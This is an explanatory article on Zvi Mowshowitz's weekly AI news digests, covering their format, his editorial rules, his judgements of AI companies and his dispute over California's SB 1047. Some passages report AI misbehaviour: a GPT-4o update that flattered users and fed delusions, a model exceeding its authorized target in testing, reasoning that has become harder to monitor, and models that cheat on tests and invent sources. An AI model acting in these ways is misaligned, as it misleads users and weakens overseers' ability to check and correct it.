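# Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly "AI #N" roundups

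## How the weekly digest is made

Zvi Mowshowitz is a writer in New York who publishes a long digest of artificial intelligence news every week, usually on a Thursday. The digests are numbered, from AI #1 in February 2023 to AI #197 on 3 December 2026. They appear on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, with a copy on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI risk. Each one combines links and quotations from the past week with his comments, and covers topics from tips on using chatbots to existential risk (the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects). He has followed AI since about 2009 and now spends most of his working time on it.

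### From Covid to Bing

Before the AI roundups, Mowshowitz used the same format for weekly posts on Covid news and argument. LessWrong's readers wanted these posts, but they conflicted with the site's rules, which steer political writing away from the front page. One moderator wrote that promoting them plainly broke the guidelines, even after the staff had talked to Mowshowitz and he had toned down the most political passages. A user objected to exempting a favoured few from the rules, and the moderator admitted to being uncomfortable with this too.

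The moderators had reasons to relax their policy of hiding the Covid posts. Some long-standing members had complained that they never knew the posts existed, and one moderator guessed that rewriting them in a neutral voice would take Mowshowitz about ten times the effort. One proposed fix was to stop hiding such posts and instead dock them 50 points in the site's voting system, so that only popular ones would reach everybody. Another was a more visible button for showing them. Mowshowitz later made much the same trade in the AI digests, which give readers the news quickly but include his opinions.

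The AI series began with *AI #1* (2023), Mowshowitz's attempt to turn a browser window full of tabs about Microsoft's Bing chatbot into a post. Microsoft had added the chatbot, also known as Sydney, to its search engine in February 2023. The chatbot's replies to users who pushed it included threats, a declaration of love to a New York Times reporter and an argument about what year it was. Mowshowitz took a list of strange conversations that another LessWrong user had compiled, shortened it, pointed readers to the original and added his own remarks. To explain how Microsoft came to release the chatbot, he quoted a long comment by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, because, he said, Gwern was better at that kind of analysis.

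Mowshowitz wanted people who had never seen LessWrong to be able to follow the digest, and told them to skip to whatever interested them. He called himself an amateur and warned that publishing quickly left experts little time to correct him beforehand. To limit the length, he left out most things older than a week and speculation about the route to human-level AI. He also left out nearly everything technical, partly because he was not up to date on it. He included proposals for making AI safer only if they related to the week's events.

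Several of those limits did not last. Later issues have regular sections for speculation and for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Mowshowitz, who had described himself as an amateur, now calls himself a journalist on the blog's About page.

### Inside an issue

*AI #197* (2026) is typical of the later format. Mowshowitz apologizes for being behind after a vacation, then turns to the week's biggest story, joint statements by US agencies and technology companies urging a fast switch to encryption that can resist quantum computers. He promises full coverage once the situation is clearer and tells readers to upgrade in the meantime. He follows with shorter notes on OpenAI's new model GPT-6.2 Astra, an essay on AI legislation by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and congressional testimony by Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

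Some of these notes just direct readers to separate posts. His verdict on Astra takes four sentences in the digest, with a bold link to a post devoted to it. Other bold links lead to posts on OpenAI's outside evaluators, charitable giving and the month's news outside AI. Someone who reads only the opening therefore gets his conclusions on the largest stories without most of the evidence for them.

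The contents list comes next. The headings recur from week to week. Many are jokes, and most carry a one-line remark. “Language Models Offer Mundane Utility” collects everyday uses of AI (“mundane utility” is his term for that usefulness), and “Language Models Don’t Offer Mundane Utility” collects the failures. In AI #197, the next sections cover Google’s latest model, test results, the choice between rival models, software agents that go shopping, deepfakes, copyright and hacking. “They Took Our Jobs” deals with employment and “Show Me the Money” with investment. The list then turns to forecasts and how fast AI is moving. The one-line remarks vary a good deal in usefulness. For the jobs section, he warns that it may be a bad time to major in computer science, but for the mundane utility section he writes only “Look at the value”, which doesn’t indicate what the section contains.

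Regulation and existential risk come late in the digest. "The Quest for Sane Regulations" is the nineteenth of thirty headings in *AI #117* (2025), followed by interviews, public argument about AI, alignment, "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" and, at the end, jokes. Mowshowitz settled on this order early. *AI #4* (2023) had 33 sections, with most of the safety questions from the 24th onward and the jokes last. On the About page he explains that he starts with utility and hopes readers will stay for the risks. This order probably makes the digest more approachable for someone who only wants to know which chatbot to use, but readers who stop early are likely to miss the subject he considers most important.

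In the contents list, Mowshowitz bolds the sections he thinks are most unusually important. In *AI #156 Part 2* (2026), he added that italics mean "highly skippable". He uses bold sparingly. Only two of the first twenty headings in *AI #197* have it, one on the speed of AI progress and one on a California report about AI. In *AI #193* (2026), he bolded the section on hacking, in a week when thieves took billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

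Within a section, Mowshowitz usually quotes a source and then gives his judgement. A passage on water use in *AI #131 Part 1* (2025) is a strong example, because it helps readers decide between a company's figure and the complaint about it, which a list of links would not do. Mowshowitz quotes Google's estimate that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model consumes 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. He notes that Google left out the water power plants use to generate the electricity, and quotes the writer Andy Masley, whose corrected total is at most 2.76 millilitres. He concludes that critics could reasonably call Google's figure misleading, since it was off by a factor of ten, but that the true figure is still too small to worry about. He also drafts a fairer headline.

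That help is a large part of what he offers. In *AI #196* (2026), Mowshowitz thanked his readers for trusting him to curate the news. How much he deserves that trust depends partly on how he handles his material.

### The working rules

Mowshowitz sets out his rules on the About page. Every post is free, and a paid subscription buys nothing extra. Anyone may reprint the material online with his name and a link, but a site that normally pays its guest authors must pay him too. These terms widen the digest's audience and let any reader check a disputed passage, but they leave his income from the blog dependent on goodwill. He also sells his time at $1,000 an hour, which can include writing a commissioned post, and the page has no rule about labelling such posts.

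Mowshowitz edits the quotations in his digest. He fixes typos and capitals, moves paragraph breaks and turns running text into numbered lists. He promises an ellipsis where he condenses for space and square brackets around some paraphrases, but he also writes that edits for length and readability will typically be unmarked, which is hard to reconcile with that promise. The edits make a week of social media posts easier to read, but a reader cannot tell from the digest alone whether a quoted sentence is exactly what the person wrote. This makes the digest a poor place to copy quotations from, and Mowshowitz himself advises checking the original where it matters.

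Mowshowitz says he does not fact-check everything. His reasons are the expense of verification, his commitment to free access, and what he calls the speed premium, the value of publishing quickly even if that means less checking. He tries to signal how far he trusts each source and holds back claims that look too doubtful. He also writes that he is unsure whether he makes too many errors or too few. Too few is possible because a weekly digest with no mistakes would take so long to check that it would come out late or cover less. Readers still bear the consequences of his mistakes. Some are trivial, such as heading his general news roundup for April 2026 "April 2025", but a misread study would be harder to spot.

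Readers report errors in the comments or by message, and Mowshowitz corrects the online version after publication. The emailed copy does not change, so he recommends the website to anyone who wants the most accurate text. He may also add a correction to a later post if the error matters to the person concerned. The LessWrong copy can also be out of date. While revising AI #1, he directed LessWrong readers to Substack, which hosts the blog, for the current version.

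Corrections to the digest can be incomplete. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that one Bing user in *AI #1* had asked for a translation from English into Ukrainian, not from Russian. The Substack text mentions Ukrainian in a parenthesis but still describes a translation from Russian.

He also uses the digest to report when other people's findings are withdrawn. When MIT disowned a student's paper on AI and research productivity in May 2025, he reprinted the abstract in *AI #117* so that readers could recognize the claim and stop relying on the paper as evidence for it.

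Mowshowitz's terms for sources are more lenient than a newspaper's. Sources can declare a remark off the record after making it, which journalists do not ordinarily allow, although he will not remove what he has already published. If he suspects that someone meant to speak in confidence, he asks. He also promises not to reveal confidences through the pattern of what he leaves out. These terms presumably make it easier for people inside AI companies to talk to him. But readers cannot know what a source has taken back, or whether he skipped a subject because it was dull or because he had promised not to discuss it.

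### Too much news for one post

Soon there was too much AI news in some weeks for a single issue. When Mowshowitz split an issue in two in June 2025, he wrote that he did not intend to make a habit of it and would raise his bar for inclusion. By late August he was splitting issues again. *AI #131 Part 1* had 21 headings, mostly on products, uses and business, and *AI #131 Part 2* (2025), planned for the following day, had 15 on policy, chips and alignment. The two parts had six more headings in total than AI #117 three months earlier. He also split the next week's issue, which ended with *AI #132 Part 2* (2025), and was still splitting issues in February 2026.

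Splitting an issue in two makes each half easier to read but doesn't reduce the total length. It also partly defeats the design of the single issue, because readers who come for product news no longer see the sections on risk as they scroll.

Mowshowitz has moved more of his coverage into standalone posts. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, he wrote three, covering the basic facts and tests, outside reactions, and his overall view, while *AI #129* (2025) carried a short summary with links. The contents list of *AI #194* (2026) opens with three entries beginning "Briefly on", including one on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 and one on AI speeding up AI research, each standing in for a longer post. By then the weekly issue had become the smaller part of his output. Of the twelve posts he published over roughly two weeks from 9 April 2026, two were numbered digests and six were about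 just two Anthropic models.

A subject can also start in the digest and later get its own post. Mowshowitz took up "handoverism", planning to let AIs take charge of the world, in *AI #195* (2026), which he posted to LessWrong under the name Zvi. Two weeks later, in *AI #197*, he gave it a heading and two paragraphs and said a full post would follow the next day. In that post, *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he argues that every alternative to handoverism he knows of is worse, except not building superintelligent AI at all. Here he used the digest partly as a notebook, and readers who want his considered argument have to follow the link to the full post.

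Mowshowitz postpones whatever doesn't fit. He began *AI #156 Part 2* with a list of topics he had postponed, including three new models and a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. In the opening of *AI #197*, he condemned a paper from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, but left covering it in full for later. So a single issue is an unreliable record of its week, and an event missing from it may be covered in the next issue or in a post in between.

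Mowshowitz has kept almost perfectly to a weekly schedule. AI #1 came out on 21 February 2023 and AI #197 on 3 December 2026, 197 weeks and two days later. One issue every seven days would have made 198. The series fell one issue behind in its first month, when AI #4 appeared on 21 March 2023, the date AI #5 would have been due. It then averaged one issue a week, with 113 in the 113 weeks to AI #117 and 80 in the 80 weeks to AI #197. Split issues do not inflate the count, because both parts share a number. AI #164 came out a day late, on a Friday, after he devoted Thursday to a podcast interview with Jensen Huang. AI #195, an hour's reading by LessWrong's estimate, came out on time while he was on his way to Las Vegas for a vacation.

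## Verdicts on the AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Mowshowitz has judged AI companies since the first issue, in February 2023. He thought then that Microsoft had been reckless, that founding OpenAI had been a historic mistake, and that Anthropic, a company set up to make AI safe, was joining the race it worried about.

### The first judgements

In *AI #1*, Mowshowitz mainly criticized Microsoft for haste. Bing's chatbot came out about two and a half months after ChatGPT, and he would not normally have expected a company like Microsoft to release something so unready. He took his explanation from Gwern, who described chief executive Satya Nadella pushing staff to launch just before Google announced its own chatbot, a deadline Gwern had inferred. Mowshowitz also cited an interview in which Nadella said he was excited about starting a new race. He rejected the excuse that nobody could have found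 the chatbot's problems in a lab. He granted that no hired team can match the whole internet, but thought Microsoft could have tested far better. He had not yet been able to try the chatbot, so he was judging from other people's transcripts.

He didn't think the chatbot had done much harm. He even hoped its threats would frighten people usefully while AI systems were still too weak to be dangerous. But it worried him that a large company had behaved this way when so little was at stake, and might do the same with a system that could escape human control.

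Mowshowitz blamed Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, for the company's existence, and put the decision to create it on a short list of the worst things anyone has ever done. Musk helped start OpenAI as a rival to Google's DeepMind lab because he did not want to leave advanced AI to its head, Demis Hassabis. Mowshowitz compares this to worrying about which monkey gets a poisoned banana, since he believes that an AI much smarter than people will by default kill everyone. He thinks that preventing this means solving a very hard technical problem on the first try, and that a race leaves less time to solve it, while each extra group adds another chance of a fatal mistake.

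Mowshowitz supported his claim of a race by quoting Bloomberg, which reported that Microsoft's move into AI search had pushed Google to release technology it would normally have held back. This is good evidence of a race over search engines, but the larger claim depends on how carefully Google would have proceeded without a rival, which he hardly argued.

Mowshowitz gave Anthropic only a few sentences. The company had hired a product team and planned to be competitive, on the theory that nobody can learn to make a very capable AI safe without building one. He replied that most people who believe they are helping the responsible company win are fooling themselves. He offered no evidence about Anthropic in particular beyond its plans to grow.

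### A guess about GPT-4

In that issue, Mowshowitz relayed Gwern's guess that the Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. This claim was easy to check a few weeks later. Gwern also guessed that Microsoft had quickly trained the model on sample conversations instead of using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Mowshowitz passed on other explanations too, including some from the AI critic Gary Marcus, but thought Gwern's was the most likely.

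Microsoft confirmed on 14 March 2023, three weeks after the issue came out, that the new Bing ran on GPT-4. Virtualization Review's *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'* (2023) reported this the same day. *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone* (Morris, 2023) quoted the company as saying that anyone who had tried the preview in the previous five weeks had used an early version of the model.

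Microsoft's confirmation showed that Gwern was right about the model, but it did not settle his guess about the training, since the company said only that it had customized GPT-4 for search. The guess about the training matters more to the verdict on Microsoft, because a company can release an early model carefully, but skipping a whole stage of training would be strong evidence of haste. Mowshowitz picked Gwern's guess out of several candidates within days and told readers how much he believed it.

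### OpenAI's flattering chatbot

By spring 2025 he was writing about OpenAI's conduct in much more detail. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users absurdly and sometimes encouraged their delusions. The company withdrew the update and gave two explanations, the first of which Mowshowitz called paper-thin.

In the second, OpenAI described how it came to release the update. It had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward in training, and these weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model did well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Expert testers who talked to it thought something was wrong, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched it. OpenAI had no test for flattery, even though its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should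 behave, discourages it.

In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025), Mowshowitz called this failure "a five-alarm fire". He wanted the expert testers to have a veto, and acknowledged that OpenAI had come close to that by promising to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the numbers looked good. He also wanted a test for everything in the Model Spec. He found no promise to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward, a practice he thought would keep producing flattery and other problems. He still thanked OpenAI for publishing the account, which he considered far better than nothing.

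Others judged OpenAI less harshly. The programmer Simon Willison had also found its first explanation thin, but in *2nd May 2025* (Willison, 2025) he wrote that he was delighted with the second and compared it to a good report on a service outage. John Pressman, a writer on language models, objected that nobody outside OpenAI knew enough to tell a five-alarm fire from a blunder at launch. Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI had revealed enough to judge the decision to launch, though he now called the process "close to" a five-alarm fire. He agreed that less was known about how the flattery had arisen in training. Mowshowitz seems to have the stronger argument, because he objected to OpenAI overruling its testers, which the company had admitted was a mistake.

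### The nonprofit's share

In the same week, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit parent would keep control of the business, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control* (2025), Mowshowitz doubted that this control would be more than nominal. He read the announcement as an admission in practice, though not in law, that the earlier plan had been illegal and one of the biggest thefts in history.

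Mowshowitz had not changed his mind when OpenAI completed its restructuring that autumn. The nonprofit now held a 26% stake, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (2025), he conceded that the earlier plan would have been much worse, but he compared the outcome to a mugging in which the mugger demands all your money and settles for half. The nonprofit had previously been entitled to most of the profits of a company worth over $500 billion, and he presumed that it had also lost much of its control.

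Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cited him on whether the nonprofit had got a bad deal. It explained that under the old structure, profits above 100 times an investor's original stake went to the nonprofit, and that the new structure has no such cap. The nonprofit lost little if OpenAI's profits never get near the old caps, but the word "theft" is easier to defend if OpenAI builds the kind of AI it is aiming for.

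### How he reviews a new model

When a company releases an important model, Mowshowitz starts with the system card, the company's own report on the model's abilities, tests and risks. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol, on 17 November 2026. Mowshowitz published his review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), four days later, while on vacation. He keeps the card's section numbers in his headings so readers can find the original passages. He covers what is new and important and tries to skip what looks as expected. This saves readers a lot of time, but they have to trust his sense of what is normal.

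Mowshowitz then compares the card with the company's promises. OpenAI's main promises are in its Preparedness Framework, which sets danger levels for a model's abilities. His headings follow OpenAI's assessment of biological threats, hacking and AI self-improvement, and then its safeguards. The GPT-4o affair shows why this comparison is useful, since OpenAI had a written rule against flattery but no test for it.

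It also helps to have someone read past the launch announcement. When OpenAI launched the original GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described the model in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) as its most aligned. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards had gone beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that during expert-led testing, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. OpenAI also reported in the system card that monitoring the model by reading its written reasoning had become substantially harder. These facts don't contradict the launch announcement, but they would leave a reader with a very different impression.

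Mowshowitz covers users' reports after the model card. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, he published a post on the model card on 20 April 2026, one on the model's abilities and people's reactions on 21 April, and one on model welfare (whether the AI itself might have interests that matter) on 22 April. Users' reactions can reveal problems that a company's tests miss, but they are often anecdotes. During the GPT-4o episode, for instance, he quoted the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy, who reported suddenly receiving at least ten times as many grand theories of consciousness per day as usual. Leahy's report fits what was going wrong, but it couldn't be used to measure the problem.

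Mowshowitz concluded in AI #197 that GPT-6.2 Astra was intelligent but had become less useful in many ways, and that he would keep using mostly Claude Opus 5.5. His verdict partly reflects what suits his own work, and someone with different work could reasonably choose differently.

### Anthropic, a "frustrating company"

By 2026 Mowshowitz was giving Anthropic far more credit than in the first issue, often alongside a complaint. In his April posts on Opus 4.7, he saw many welfare concerns with the model and thanked Anthropic for making it possible to discuss them at all.

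Mowshowitz judged Anthropic more harshly in October, after a draft federal AI bill the company had written leaked. He thought the bill might be no better than passing nothing. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, explained that the draft put existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things Anthropic wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz answered that people take a circulated bill as what its author is asking for. He thought that if this was Anthropic's opening request, the company would settle for something unacceptable.

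A week later, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the company as a whole in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which goes through an exchange between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin's nine complaints included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a new version of Anthropic's safety policy that dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying its model Claude Mythos, filtering strictly for biological dangers, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better.

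Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had given up a good deal by making these choices, and he saw no nefarious scheme behind them. But he thought other legitimate considerations had forced several of them, which makes them weaker evidence of the company's character. His verdict depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. If careful work by people who care about safety is enough, he thinks Anthropic is doing well and needs to fix some sloppy operations. If the problem is much harder, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone, however good Anthropic is compared with its rivals. Two days later, in *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic “remains a frustrating company”.

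### Google, Meta and xAI

In the same issue he judged Google's Gemini 4 Argon good but not fully at the frontier, and complained that Google had announced a stronger model, Carbon, before anyone could use it. He commented briefly on Meta and xAI in *AI #115* (2025), mocking Mark Zuckerberg for seeming to want only Meta's own Llama models to write the code for Llama. He liked the idea of using xAI's Grok to choose what people see on Twitter but doubted it would happen.

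### What changed his mind

Anthropic's conduct seems to have changed Mowshowitz's view the most. In 2023 he had little to judge the company on except its plan to compete. By October 2026 he could point to bold stands, an unusual governance structure and a safety culture that he called relatively strong, though still inadequate. He kept a milder form of his 2023 objection to racing, noting that Anthropic makes very good models and that this was not entirely a good thing.

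His opinion of OpenAI changed less. He still praises the company at times, and in AI #197 he called an essay it published on keeping people in control of the future "excellent". But he considered OpenAI's restructuring a theft both before and after the terms improved.

Mowshowitz's verdicts on particular models change much faster, because the models themselves change quickly. In May 2025 he mainly used OpenAI's o3, with Claude as his first fallback, and by December 2026 he had moved mostly to Claude. Google's announcement of Carbon made his review of Argon's safety documents largely out of date within about two weeks.

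### Is he fair to the companies?

Pressman's objection to the "five-alarm fire" is one complaint that Mowshowitz was too hard on a company. Another critic, who writes as lumpenspace, thought he was panicking over models, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, that cheat on tests and invent sources. Mowshowitz denied panicking, but granted that someone could reasonably accuse him of treating each new result as proof of what he already believed. His firm views about where AI is heading make that a real risk, even though he acknowledges it.

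Mowshowitz disclosed in the first issue that he owned shares in Microsoft and Google. He attacked Microsoft anyway, while telling readers that its future in AI looked bright.

Mowshowitz relies on Anthropic's product every week, which a reader could take as a sign that he favours the company. But 19 months earlier he mainly used an OpenAI model, and he criticised Anthropic's draft bill about as harshly as he ever criticised OpenAI's testing. He also printed Amodei's reply to Calvin in full.

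His summary of that reply was less fair to Anthropic. He told readers they could skip the letter and rely on his summary, which reduced Amodei's case to Anthropic's sacrifices and good overall record. It left out Amodei's central argument, that a frontier company that builds AI responsibly can raise standards across the industry, and that much of what Calvin criticized follows from this strategy. Mowshowitz had rejected that kind of reasoning in 2023, and readers who took his advice would not have known that Amodei was still making the argument.

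## The dispute over California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Mowshowitz read SB 1047 as closely as he reads system cards. The bill, which California state senator Scott Wiener had just introduced, would set safety duties for developers of the most capable AI models. Before training such a model, a developer would have to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could rule out certain hazardous capabilities. These included making it much easier to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or to do $500 million of damage by hacking critical infrastructure. A developer who could not rule them out would have to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and follow official guidance. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would issue some of that guidance and collect reports.

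By August, legislators had dropped the new office, limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and asked developers only for "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. The Senate had already passed the bill 32–1, and the Assembly passed it 48–16, according to Scott Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because it covered only the largest models and smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed Wiener's milder SB 53, which relies mainly on transparency.

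Mowshowitz's first post on SB 1047 was partly an attack on an article by the policy writer Dean Ball, who thought the bill would effectively outlaw new open-source AI models. Ball answered in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* (2024). Readers can check much of their argument against the bill.

### Which models it would catch

The bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, an amount no company had yet reached. It also covered models that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on standard tests, and models that fell short on a particular test but had similar general capability.

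Mowshowitz thought this obviously meant only frontier models. He counted at most three existing models that might qualify (GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and perhaps Claude), none of them open. If any other companies had to worry later, he expected them to be Meta and the French company Mistral, "not small start-ups". Ball replied that Mistral was a startup, less than a year old and almost certainly with fewer than 50 employees. Ball expected open models that matched GPT-4 to become common, as models that matched GPT-3.5 already had.

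Mowshowitz was right about the models of February 2024, but Ball was right about the drafting. The performance test had no minimum cost, so it could cover a small company that built a strong model cheaply. The test was also vague enough that two supporters of the bill read it differently. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, placed GPT-4 below the test's threshold in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* (2024), although Mowshowitz had listed it as a model that might be above it.

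Ball's forecast came true quickly. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model it described as competitive with GPT-4. That December the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, another strong open-weight model, and said its final training run cost under $6 million. Mowshowitz had conceded only that "maybe some will in the future", which made the development sound more distant than the five months it took.

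But the forecast does not show that SB 1047 would have outlawed these models. The February text compared a model's performance with that of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, and most estimates put GPT-4 well below that amount. Mowshowitz also read the bill as letting a model that trailed the best existing one pass as safe almost automatically, which he considered a possible loophole. The final text had no performance test and covered a newly trained model only if its training exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million. Meta had used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations on Llama 3.1. The February text would have been hardest on a small company whose cheap model led the field, and neither Llama nor V3 fits that description.

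### Duties before training

Ball had also written that the bill imposed the precautionary principle, the idea that an activity should wait until someone has shown it to be safe. Mowshowitz did not think the bill required this before training. As he read it, a developer who could not show in advance that a model would be safe could still train it, but had to certify it afterwards.

Ball answered by quoting the bill, which listed nine requirements that a developer without a safety determination had to meet "before initiating training of a covered model". These included guarding the model against theft, even by sophisticated attackers, building the capability for a prompt full shutdown, and implementing all covered guidance.

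Ball was right. Mowshowitz had summarized this part of the bill earlier in the same post and praised it for addressing safety before training began. Mowshowitz was right on a narrower point, that a developer who met the requirements could usually go ahead. But the version Alexander read that spring also required developers to "refrain from initiating training" if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Alexander thought this made less sense than the other rules, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and he wanted legislators to clarify it. When Mowshowitz went through the final text in August, he described the duties before training correctly and at length.

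### The perjury clause

Ball complained that Mowshowitz had never mentioned prison. Under the bill, developers would certify their safety determinations under penalty of perjury, and Ball took this to mean that anyone who called a model safe and turned out to be wrong risked four years in jail. He acknowledged that perjury usually requires a knowingly false statement, which is hard to make about an uncertain future, but he still preferred to read the bill as written.

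Ball was wrong about honest errors, even on a literal reading, because California's Penal Code limits perjury to people who state as true something they know to be false. Alexander, who is also a doctor, pointed out that he often signs medical forms under penalty of perjury and does not go to jail when a diagnosis is wrong. But Ball was right to object that Mowshowitz left out the penalty for lying when he told developers who could show their model was safe that they were "golden". The final bill had no criminal penalties.

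### As written or as enforced

Mowshowitz thought Ball was making a more basic mistake in assuming that officials enforce every law to the letter. He borrowed a joke from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing that everyone would be in jail within the week if officials did.

Ball saw no other practical way to analyse a bill. He said officials do enforce some laws literally, citing the experience of people who have tried to build nuclear power plants in America, and he thought agencies had spent two decades interpreting other laws as broadly as they could. Courts can narrow a bad law, but a young company may run out of money before they do. He also argued that once enforcement is discretionary, everything depends on who exercises that discretion.

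Ball's is the better general method, because legislators vote on the text and the officials who apply it later may not share the author's intentions. But he applied it unevenly. He left the bill's very broad definition of artificial intelligence out of his criticism because he expected courts to narrow it, yet he read the perjury clause as though courts would not narrow that. Mowshowitz was also inconsistent. By August he was relying on the exact wording himself when he told worried readers that no agency could lower the $100 million threshold because the text did not allow it.

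Not everyone in his comments was satisfied. One reader imagined Newsom seeing a fake picture online and ordering his attorney general to shut down the chatbot that made it. Another answered that the bill defined critical harm too specifically for that and offered to bet on how a court would rule. The first reader was more worried that official guidance would gradually push companies to censor their models without any court involvement. The final bill still allowed such guidance but did not require developers to follow it.

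### Open-weight models

Mowshowitz had pointed out that the bill was lenient towards adaptations of open models, and Ball conceded that he should have written that it threatened new open-source *foundation* models, the large base models that other developers adapt. But Ball thought the freedom to adapt a model was worth little if nobody could lawfully release one.

Many critics based this fear on a misreading of the shutdown rule. They thought a developer would have to switch off copies on other people's computers, which it cannot do, but the rule covered only copies under the developer's control. Alexander reported that the magazine Asterisk, which had published a summary of the bill by Mowshowitz, checked this meaning with Wiener's office. Mowshowitz called the rule a special exemption for open models and warned that it could prove a serious danger.

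The rules on modified copies were a bigger problem. Under the final text, the original developer remained responsible for versions that other people fine-tuned (trained further) for less than $10 million. In the comments under Aaronson's post, Aaron Roth asked whether a developer would have to assess every model that someone could make with $9.9 million of fine-tuning. Nick Moran could not see how anyone could do that, even in principle, except by never releasing the weights. He added that the bill set no spending limit for copies combined with other software.

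Aaronson did not deny that the clause could stop a release, but he thought the bill would be ineffective without it, because anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train away its safeguards. In his view, the law was meant to prevent the release of a model that its developer knew could help someone start a pandemic.

Mowshowitz argued much the same, writing that if the bill burdened open models more, that would be because they were more dangerous. This is reasonable, but he conceded more to Ball here than in his first post, where he stressed that the bill would ban no existing open model. The bill was meant to stop some future open models. Alexander said so openly and thought this sounded good, though he admitted that he did not know what would happen to open-source AI after that.

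### The charge of slant

Ball thought the argument came from a deep disagreement about existential risk, and probably about the nature of intelligence. That fits the dispute over open models, where a person's view depends heavily on how soon they expect dangerous ones. It doesn't explain the mistakes about training and perjury, which either man could have avoided by reading the text more carefully. Supporters also didn't need to share Mowshowitz's fears. Aaronson thought the bill would make the most difference if dangers emerged gradually, and that a committed pessimist might find it nearly irrelevant. Mowshowitz himself worried that the bill had loopholes and weak penalties, and would do little against existential threats.

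The slant is easier to see in how he treated opponents. In February he misspelled Ball's name, compared critics like Ball to the boy who cried wolf, and called the idea that the bill would end American leadership in AI "laughable". In August he answered many objections under headings that began "False Claim", and accused Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz of leading a deliberate campaign of falsehoods. Some of the claims were false, and he had heard of an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people were confident that the government could not lower the $100 million threshold. He also wrote that there were good reasons to oppose the bill, but he spent far more space on the bad ones, and a reader who relied on him would probably have underestimated critics like Ball and Moran.

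He also criticized parts of the bill. He called its plan for a public computing cluster a terrible idea, saw economic costs in a clause that would have forced sellers of computing power to publish uniform prices, and disliked California acting as if it were the federal government. His relations with Ball survived the dispute. Ball recommended Mowshowitz's blog to his own readers in the rebuttal, and in November 2026 Mowshowitz quoted Ball, by then at OpenAI, on how slowly large companies were adopting AI.

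### Whom he persuaded

Alexander is the clearest example of someone Mowshowitz influenced. He was sceptical at first, partly because he distrusts California's legislature and partly because people on Twitter were saying the bill would ban open-source AI or even all AI. He credited Mowshowitz's closer reading with showing him that the bill was pretty good and that others had misrepresented it. He then endorsed it, urged his readers to study Mowshowitz's analysis, and offered to bet that no big AI company would leave California if it passed.

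Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years' leave at OpenAI, recommended one of Mowshowitz's posts among a few explanations, along with articles in TechCrunch and Vox. He does not say that it changed his mind. Roth's question about fine-tuning, in the comments there, came from Mowshowitz's summary. Roth said he had not read the bill himself, so any mistake in the summary would have misled readers like him about what the bill said.

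These people were bloggers, academics and their readers, not legislators. An amendment that someone in Sacramento traced to Mowshowitz would be evidence that he affected the bill itself. Changes in the direction he wanted would be weaker evidence, but the amendments were mixed. Legislators removed the pricing clause he had doubted, but kept a version of the public computing cluster. They also removed the Frontier Model Division, which he had valued because he thought the government badly needed people who understood these models. In February he had worried that the penalties were too weak, and by August most fines applied only after a disaster or when one was imminent. He gave much of the credit for the late changes to Anthropic, which had asked for many of them in a letter. He still called the result "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get".

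### The White House takes control

In spring 2026 the federal government began to control AI much more strongly than SB 1047 would have, without passing a law. It stepped in to stop Anthropic from giving more customers access to Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* described this as a request, citing the Wall Street Journal, and noted that the White House had no specific authority to block a model. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* (2026), Mowshowitz called it an order. A company can legally refuse a request, although Anthropic may have felt it had little choice.

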